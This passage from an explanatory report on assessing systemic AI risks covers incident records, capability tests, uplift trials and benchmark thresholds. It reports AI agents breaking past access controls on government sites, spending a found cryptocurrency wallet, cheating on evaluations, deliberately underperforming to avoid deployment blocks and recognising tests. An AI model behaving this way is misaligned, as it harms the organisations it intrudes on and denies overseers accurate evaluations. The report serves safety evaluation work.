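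A narrower catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers misbehaviour by AI agents. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, which the company publishes with its models, three from a post by OpenAI, and two that companies shared anonymously. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will contribute more incidents than one that does neither, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

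| Record | How an event gets in | What is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | The press covers it. | Harms no journalist hears about |
| AI Incident Database | Someone submits a report. | Harms the victims do not notice or do not connect with AI |
| Catalogue of agent incidents | Mostly, a company publishes it. | Cases that companies missed or kept to themselves |
| OpenAI's disclosures page | OpenAI discovers it and decides to publish. | Other companies' cases, and those OpenAI has not found |

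Ziosi and colleagues point out that voluntary databases may over-represent the events that attract the most attention, which are not necessarily the most probable or severe. Journalists may write fifty articles about a chatbot that insults a celebrity but none about a biased model that wrongly refuses loans to a thousand people, because each of those people sees only one refusal.

For rare catastrophes, an empty record is almost no evidence of safety. Suppose that catastrophes of some kind occur at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is

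P(none) = e^(−λT)

If the rate of catastrophes is 1% a year, there is a 96% chance of four years without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. Even this assumes that the rate stays the same while the models improve, which is unlikely. The agent catalogue states that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or detect.

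### OpenAI's nineteen cases

The most informative set of incidents so far comes from OpenAI. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the discovery on DSEwiki, the company said that there was still no clear standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that do not look like ordinary security incidents (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It published the first six reports under a new disclosure framework that month (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October its page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), most of them from May or June.

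In two of the four cases added in October, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether an act was permissible, and the model went ahead with it. In one, a government website blocked an agent's request for data on hospital beds, and the agent got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data. In the other, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. Its reasoning described the money as "effectively abandoned".

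Both agents, like the hypothetical agent with the sales report, had an ordinary task, met an obstacle and had enough skill and access to get past it. That sequence of events is more useful for writing risk scenarios than the number of cases.

The likely cause of the behaviour is also useful to know. An automated grader, an AI model that marks another model's work, did not consistently flag what the agent did on the hospital website. Forlini also cites an essay by Yoshua Bengio, chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, who argues that there is reason to believe OpenAI's agents were rewarded for successful cheating during training, because a scoring program that misses cheating still rewards it. If he is right, any provider that trains agents with automated graders has reason to look for the same problem.

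The Medicare case shows how slowly such information can travel. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

- 19 June: The agent tries to get non-public data from a national health institute and fails. It then breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
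- 12 August: By this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency notices the email until the next afternoon.
- 15 September: The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists.

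The public learned of the breach later that month, about three months after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

Faster reporting would have removed only part of the delay. Under the Code, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved. OpenAI took 29 days to email the agency after recording the incident, which would be far too long by that standard. The first 54 days would not count, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. It has since extended its monitoring to all its training and evaluation traffic, which should shorten this part of the delay more than any deadline would.

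Dividing 19 cases by billions of runs could understate the risk, because nobody knows how many cases the review missed and most of the runs may have offered no opportunity to do harm. The number of published cases is also a poor guide to how many outsiders were affected. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

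### Forecasting from trends

Incident records cover only past events, so a provider also needs forecasts for capabilities that no model has yet. These forecasts use trends in computing power, training efficiency, data supply and energy use to estimate when a capability may arrive. Forecasting suits risks that grow with capability, such as cyber offence and loss of control.

For every risk with risk tiers, the Code requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts or surveys produced jointly with other providers.

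A simple forecast combines two of the trends:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Patel and Han estimate that training became about 44 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, which is a factor of roughly 1.9 a year. If a provider also triples its training compute every year, its effective compute grows by a factor of about 5.6 a year. A dangerous capability that is likely to appear at 30 times the effective compute of the provider's current model would then be about two years away. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would say three years and might plan the safeguards a year too late.

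The figure of 30 is the weak point, because nobody knows in advance how much compute a given capability needs. The estimates of efficiency and compute are uncertain too. The calculation also leaves out techniques applied after the initial training, which Bengio and colleagues note are a growing source of improvements.

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by tracking capabilities directly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The Code generally requires signatories to reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, so a framework written for ten-minute tasks could have been badly out of date by its first review. But the trend may not continue, as Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will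 slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its next generation of models might pose high cybersecurity risks, a forecast that can be checked against later events. The OECD monitor's entry describes the danger as misuse that could lead to cyberattacks on businesses and industrial systems. About six months after the warning, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, and the breach at Hugging Face followed in July.

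The warning was right about the capability and came early enough to be useful. However, the harm came about differently from the way the monitor's entry described. In these two cases, OpenAI's own agents did the damage during the company's internal work, and no criminal misused the models. A provider that had prepared only for malicious customers, by refusing suspicious requests or checking who its users were, would have had little protection. This is also a lenient test, because a warning of "high" risk with no date or probability is hard to prove wrong, and the company that issued it was building the models and so knew more than most forecasters would.

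### Evidence from use

Once a model is on the market, the provider can observe its effects. This evidence also feeds into the list of risks, though it is usually about the provider's own model and so is not model-independent. It is useful for identifying harms that depend on how people use a model, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data. Integration data show which sectors and products use a model, application data show how people interact with those products, and impact data record the resulting harms. All three have gaps. Much of the integration data comes from voluntary reports and surveys, few firms collect application data in a standard form, and detailed logs raise privacy problems. A provider that knows its own chatbot well may still know almost nothing about a hospital's note-taking tool built on the same model.

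To fill these gaps, the Code suggests measures including anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They usually may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

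User reports are a natural source of evidence, but users do not notice everything. OpenAI uses AI models to review millions of conversations for misbehaviour, and some of the problems it found seemed imperceptible to users. It also found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. A worsening mood is therefore a good reason to review a conversation, but a provider that reviewed only those conversations could miss most violations. For example, if the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, then about 82% of all violations occur in conversations where the mood did not worsen.

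Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, are especially useful because they are usually more common than disasters. The Medicare agent's failed attempt on the health institute an hour or a day earlier would have been worth knowing about, whether or not it did harm. But a failed attempt often leaves the intended victim with nothing to report, so the provider has to find the attempt in its own logs. The Code asks signatories to include any relevant data on near misses when they report a serious incident.

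Monitoring that begins at release would not have detected the Medicare agent, because it was internal. The Code defines post-market monitoring as the period from a model's release to its withdrawal, but its duties to track serious incidents cover a model's whole life, including development.

### When wide use makes a flaw systemic

Monitoring also shows how many people use a model, which can matter as much as what the model can do. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. They argue that flaws such as bias can become systemic risks through wide use, whether or not the model is among the most advanced. They propose that providers above a certain threshold report their reach, measured for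 example by access through user interfaces and through APIs, which let other software use a model.

Suppose a model gives one user in a million seriously harmful medical advice each week. With 50,000 weekly users, this happens about once every 20 weeks, and the provider may never hear of it. With 70 million, it happens 70 times a week. The model is the same in both cases, so a capability test would give the same result. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 700 million people, ten times the larger figure, were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

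Counting direct users is practical, but it misses some of the people at risk. When an employer screens job applications with a model, usually only the recruiter interacts with it. One recruiter may process ten thousand applications, so a model with few users could still affect many people. A measure of reach meant to capture discrimination should therefore also count the people affected by decisions the model helps to make, even though a provider would find that number harder to obtain.

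Reach also does not settle the legal question, because a provider could still decide that a widespread but ordinary flaw fails the specificity test.

### Plausible for models of a kind

Except for a provider's records of its own model, this evidence can show that a risk is plausible for models of a certain kind, but not that a particular model poses it. The Medicare breach is direct evidence about one OpenAI agent, which had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards. Another company whose model is equally good at coding can learn from it that such a break-in is possible, but not whether its own agent would do the same, because that agent's training, tools and safeguards may differ. If the company has never searched its logs as OpenAI did, the absence of known incidents should not reassure it either.

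The evidence is enough to put the risk on the company's list and to suggest a test. The company could build a copy of a statistics website in a closed environment, leave a security flaw in the copy, and ask the agent for figures that the site blocks access to. It would then see whether the agent reports that access is blocked or breaks in.

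## How do capability tests show that a model poses a risk?

The copied statistics website would test an agent's propensity to break in, whereas a capability test measures whether it can. If an agent could not break into such a site even with every encouragement, its propensity to do so would hardly matter for this risk. But a test score is evidence about a risk only if the evaluators can explain how the score relates to it.

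### From a scenario to a tier

For cyber offence, the connection has six steps:

1. Scenario. The provider describes how the harm could happen. Suppose that criminals with modest skills have bought a stolen login to a mid-sized company. They want a model to take over the rest of the company's network so that they can demand a ransom.
2. Capability. The provider works out what the model would have to do. Here it would have to find weaknesses, exploit them and move from one machine to the next, without losing its way over dozens of steps.
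3. Task. Evaluators build a harmless exercise that takes the same skills. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI for short, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from first access onwards.
4. Elicitation. Evaluators try to bring out everything the model can do. They give it suitable tools, clear instructions and plenty of computing power, and often disable the safeguards that would make it refuse.
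5. Score. They run the model several times and count how often it succeeds, or how far it gets.
6. Tier. The provider checks which risk tier the score reaches, and therefore which safeguards the model needs.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range involving a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. It drew no such conclusion about well-defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore supports the ransom scenario for a company with poor security,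 but not yet for a bank.

How much a score proves depends on whether the exercise is easier or harder than the real task. The Last Ones is easier than most real attacks, so a model that failed it despite good elicitation would probably also fail against a real company. If an exercise is harder than the real task, success is alarming, but failure is poor evidence of safety. Evaluators therefore need easier exercises to rule out a risk and harder ones to confirm it.

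The last step works only if the tier is defined precisely enough for a test score to show whether the model has reached it. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or skills that the model gains after the test. For example, if a tier begins at a 50% success rate, a provider might act when its model reaches 30%.

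Reaching a risk tier can lead a developer to delay a model's release and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own framework, as Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. The threshold covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed public access, added containment measures inside the company and strengthened the model's refusals. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI.

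### Questions, long tasks, simulations and red-teaming

The cheapest tests are question sets. MMLU-Pro, for example, has multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and GPQA-diamond has questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. A question set can show that a model has the knowledge a scenario requires. It is also useful for comparing models, since they all answer the same questions. Under the Code, a provider may skip outside evaluations for a new model if it scores no higher than an already assessed model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, and if there are no new scenarios or other signs of greater risk.

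A model's knowledge does not necessarily make its users more skilled. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that readers often treat biology benchmark scores as predictions of how much a model would help a beginner, even though experts write the questions in technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer.

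Long tasks test whether a model can apply its knowledge itself. Evaluators give it a computer, some tools and a goal, then check the result, so a plausible description of an attack earns no credit. They can express the results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens a task. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

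Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, clearly exceeded that trend, but the institute could not measure precisely by how much. It had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its score shows only the minimum it can do.

Simulations test whether a model can combine its skills into a whole attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved one cyber range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what attackers could do if the safeguards failed, not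 what an ordinary customer can do.

Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*), has already lost much of its value for comparing the strongest models. Experts take a long time to build each new range, but a single new model can solve it.

In red-teaming, people or other AI models play the attacker and try to make a model do something harmful. Red teams often target the safeguards that other capability tests switch off. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, and ran new automated attacks. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. However, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming alone cannot show whether a model systematically helps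 a whole population of non-experts. Showing this requires a comparison with people who do not have the model.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators let a model try a simulated attack 30 times and it fails every time. If p is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

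(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident only that the model succeeds in less than about 9.5% of attempts. At that rate, criminals who tried ten times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 1%, the evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row. If each attempt used 100 million tokens, as AISI's longest runs do, that would take 30 billion tokens.

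The attempts may also not be independent. If a broken tool makes the model fail all 30 times, the failures don't show that it lacks the skill being tested. Similarly, the first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. But AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

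Success rates are also uncertain when there are few attempts. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, an exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it runs from about 26% to 88%. Mythos Preview's improvement on The Last Ones could therefore easily have been luck. Solving Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because no model had solved that range before. The exact rate may not matter much to the criminals in the ransom scenario, since they can try again.

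### Measuring how much a model helps people

Many scenarios depend on what a person can do with a model's help. A human uplift study measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because it does not specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates or even whether the effect is positive.

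In the clearest design, chance decides who gets the model. Take an invented trial in which 200 people attempt a task, half of them with the model and the internet and half with the internet alone. With the model 40 of 100 succeed, and without it 25 of 100 do. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and the usual formula gives its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have shifted it:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

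The 95% interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 6.5, or roughly 2 to 28 points. So the model probably helps, but it might barely help or might more than double the success rate. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many people.

Suppose a provider has set a risk tier at an uplift of 10 points. The estimated uplift is above 10, but the interval around it also includes much smaller values. If the provider waits until the whole interval lies above 10, it may release a dangerous model. The Code's safety margin requires more caution than this, because the provider has to allow for the uncertainty of its tests when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

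Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models did not have their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that simulated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

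Only 4 of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This doesn't show that the models were useless. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

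The partial results were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with the models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably gave beginners modest help in the laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weaker evidence about current ones.

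The participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) were also beginners in biology, but they answered questions or wrote code instead of doing laboratory work. Those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

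This seems plausible, especially since participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People may learn manual skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions. But the figure of 4.16 needs care, because a rise from 5% to 21% and one from 20% to 83% both give about that ratio, though the second would matter far more in most scenarios. The written and multiple-choice part of the study also had only ten participants, so a few unusually good or bad users could have influenced the result.

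Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, studied planning, a stage between answering questions and working in a laboratory. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, and another had an unreleased frontier model from the start. A third group wrote plans without the model and revised them the next day with its help. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

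The team had defined "material uplift" in advance as an improvement in a rating of at least a tenth of its scale, and by more than chance could explain, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet experts rated some of the instructions in every field as expert-level, from 19% in the biological field to 69% in the chemical one. Good instructions evidently do not guarantee much better plans. A provider that had tested only the quality of the model's answers would have reported a risk in all four fields.

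The double requirement helps prevent false alarms, but it may miss real dangers. A model that greatly improves existing plans could be useful to people who already have a plan, even if it adds little for those starting from nothing. The team partly allowed for this by adding safeguards where results came close to the threshold as well as where they met it. When the team retested the mitigated model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. However, the experts could only estimate how well the plans would work, because carrying them out would be unethical.

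A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group has. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether a new model, Beam, helped a beginner plan a biological attack more than another model, Kimi K3, did. The difference was not statistically significant, and the developer treated it as one piece of evidence among several. Comparing a new model with an existing one is useful for deciding whether to release it, because withholding a model protects few people if an equally helpful one is already available. But this comparison can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of five successive models raises people's success rate by 4 percentage points, each looks only slightly more helpful than the one before, even though the fifth raises the rate by 20 points compared with using the internet alone.

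### Looking for risks that nobody listed

All these tests start from a harm that someone has already thought of. The designers of a cyber range decide what counts as a successful attack, and those of an uplift study decide which task people attempt. The result can show that the risk is larger or smaller than expected, but an unrelated danger usually does not affect the score. For example, when OpenAI's model used money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, a program that checked only whether the model had completed its task would have recorded a success.

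Open-ended testing, which the Code requires for every systemic risk, has no fixed pass mark. Testers might give a model varied jobs, new combinations of tools and more time than usual, then read through everything it did. They look for anything that earlier models did not do or that nobody asked for, such as spending someone else's money.

Some tests fix the type of risk but leave the method open. Zero Energy had no planted way in, so the models could use methods its designers hadn't expected. The evaluation company Irregular went further and used real software as targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. The flaws were new, but the risk being tested was still cyber offence. Red-teaming becomes a form of open-ended testing if the testers are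 free to look for any kind of harm.

Results from open-ended tests are hard to turn into numbers. A tester who finds one strange act in 200 transcripts cannot easily say how often it would happen in normal use, and a tester who finds none may have given the model the wrong tasks. But once a surprising result is on the list of risks, the provider can write a scenario for it and build a test that measures how often it happens.

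### Rules for a good test

The Code sets three quality standards for the tests in a full risk assessment. The lighter tests that providers run at trigger points do not have to meet them.

The first standard, internal validity, means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The Code's suggestions include large enough samples, repeated runs, blinded judges and keeping the test questions out of the training data. It also calls for evaluation teams to have the resources to look for software bugs and refusals that make a model seem weaker than it is. Reading through a model's attempts is often the only way to find such problems, as with the first results on Cooling Tower.

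External validity means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Evaluators can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world, as AISI did when it noted that its range had no active defenders. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data and methods. Reproducibility can conflict with security, because a published set of questions about weapons might help an attacker and would probably end up in the training data of later models. The Code allows providers to show reproducibility by releasing their materials securely to the AI Office.

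A separate rule on elicitation requires evaluators to at least match the methods of the attackers in their scenario and the tools and software that the model will have in normal use. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. At an assumed price of €10 per million tokens, such a group could pay for a thousand attempts of 100 million tokens each.

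By that standard, the 2.5 million tokens in AISI's time-horizon tests are far too few. The institute chose this limit to keep results comparable over the years, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. The laboratory trial has a similar limitation. Its participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image to them. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Both studies are useful for other purposes, but a provider that relied on either to rule out the risk from a determined attacker would probably not meet the Code's rule.

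A provider must use outside evaluators unless its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or it has searched early enough for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the additional uncertainty.

### Recognising high-impact capabilities

The tests described so far each concern a single risk. The AI Act also raises the question of whether a model has high-impact capabilities at all. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest answering this question with benchmark scores, which measure capability more directly than training compute does.

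Their method combines several benchmarks into one number. They use principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this combination can serve as a measure of general capability. In an example with 33 models and four benchmarks, it accounted for 69% of the variation in scores. The example gave this formula:

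Score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

The letters stand for a model's scores, each between 0 and 1, on GPQA-diamond (G), MMLU-Pro (P), the hard mathematics problems in MATH-level-5 (M) and the short programming tasks in HumanEval (H). The full proposal adds two tests of longer work in software and machine learning. A regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. With GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model, the threshold was 0.99.

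To save money, providers would test in three stages, with cut-offs that are also only illustrative:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%.
3. Those that pass take the other benchmarks and receive an overall score.

The ranking of models is fairly stable. When the researchers removed any one benchmark, about 95% of all pairs of models stayed in the same order. But which side of the threshold a model falls on can still be arbitrary when its score is close. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have fallen below the threshold, but about three more correct answers among the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it above.

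Poor elicitation can cause more serious errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. It scored 50% on MMLU-Pro, so it would have been screened out at the first stage. Hobbhahn and colleagues knew about this fault and present the example only as a demonstration. A regulator using the method would need to check low scores as carefully as high ones, particularly since a provider could gain from its model underperforming.

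The benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The study describes HumanEval as possibly too easy for the best models in 2025, and recommends that regulators update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Frequent updates fit a legal definition that refers to the most advanced models, but a provider's model might be covered in January and exempt in July.

A bigger limitation is that a general score can hide a dangerous strength by averaging it with other results. A model that improved from 85% to a perfect score on HumanEval would raise its general score by only about 0.3 points, however useful its programming skill might be to an attacker. ESM3, the protein model, could not answer the questions at all.

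### Adding a second trigger

Vanschoren, one of the three researchers, takes up this problem in a separate study for the Joint Research Centre, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). He argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier may still be dangerous. He proposes classifying a model as posing systemic risk if it has either a high general capability score or a bad result on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour.

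Such benchmarks already exist. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity quite mature, but those for harmful manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI model tries to persuade another to hand over money, but a good result might not carry over to persuading people. AILuminate, a broader benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models give unacceptable responses more than 10% of the time.

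Vanschoren would also test in two stages to limit the cost. Every general-purpose model would take inexpensive tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that show high capability or warning signs, or are meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to detailed tests for risks such as cyber offence and CBRN weapons.

The proposal doesn't make fully clear whether a model must set off both triggers or just one. If both are required, a very capable model could avoid classification by refusing harmful requests in the tests, even if an attacker could easily remove its safeguards. If one is enough, the second trigger would cover weaker models, as Vanschoren wants, but this may conflict with the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The second reading is better for finding risks, though it might require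 a change in the law.

The two stages also work against the purpose of the second trigger. A model with mediocre general scores but unusual skill in biology or hacking would probably pass the first stage unnoticed, because that stage checks only for warning signs of manipulation and loss of control. Adding a few inexpensive questions on biology and cybersecurity to the first stage would catch many of these models. The questions would only need to show which models need the more expensive tests, not prove that a model is dangerous.

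## When do capability tests mislead?

Screening questions save work only if the provider can trust a low score. A low score can understate the model's ability because the evaluators failed to bring it out, or because the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed. An accurate score can also mislead if the tests cover the wrong abilities or if someone reads the score as an estimate of risk.

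### Ability that the test misses

A capability score measures a model together with the instructions, tools and computing power that the evaluators gave it. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting, connected tools and the other software in a product. If the evaluators get any of these wrong, the model can fail tasks it could have done, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it ran out of tokens.

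New tools can cause a test score to understate what a model can do, even long after the test. For example, suppose a hypothetical agent must complete a 32-step attack in which any mistake ends the attempt. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes about 19% of its attempts (0.95³²). A new tool that lets it check its own work might raise its success rate per step to 98%, and it would then complete about 52%. That would move the model into a risk tier that begins at 50% without any retraining.

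Evaluators can reduce the first problem by getting better access. In June 2026, METR, which evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its own agent software. When the available tools change after a test, the provider has to repeat it, and treat the old score as a minimum until then.

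Even with this access, METR had trouble producing a number because the model cheated. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task did not allow, for example to get at hidden tests or code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

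A model's score can depend on how evaluators count cheating. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30, it scores 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 62.5% if those 20 tasks are left out. None of these scores is clearly right, because the model may or may not have been able to solve the 20 tasks honestly. Evaluators can publish all three scores, but they have to find the cheating first. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some cases.

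In one of AISI's cases, a configuration mistake made a cyber test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The model failed the test, but a provider looking for loss-of-control risks would learn far more from the attempt than from the score.

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, reports that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence at that time of models trying it spontaneously.

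OpenAI ran a test that falls between those two cases. Its o3 model, now an old one, answered questions after learning that a high score would block its deployment. Nobody told it to score low or gave it a goal. The released model took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% late in its capability training, and the researchers think the consequences for deployment were at least part of the motive. They also reversed the test so that a low score would block deployment. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the original test, where the model had a reason to underperform.

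A model that could solve 60% of tasks would still score about 53.5% if it sandbagged in 10.8% of its attempts, and evaluators who counted the best of several attempts would hardly see a difference. Consistent underperformance in one dangerous subject would be a much bigger problem. Evaluators can look for it by comparing the model's score there with its results in neighbouring subjects and with the results of similar models. They can also train the model briefly on the task. A sharp rise in the score suggests that the model already had the skill, though the training may have taught some of it.

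### When the model recognises the test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations mainly measure propensity, because they test whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a chance to do otherwise.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. The 96% figure also doesn't show that the model can distinguish tests from real work, because that depends on how often it has the same thought in real use. If it did so in 90% of real jobs, the thought would be only 1.07 times as likely in a test (0.96 / 0.90), and would barely help the model distinguish the two. If it did so in 1% of real jobs, the thought would be 96 times as likely in a test, and the model could behave differently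 in the two settings. OpenAI's data suggest that such thoughts can be rare in practice. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns, though these turns came from models other than the one tested.

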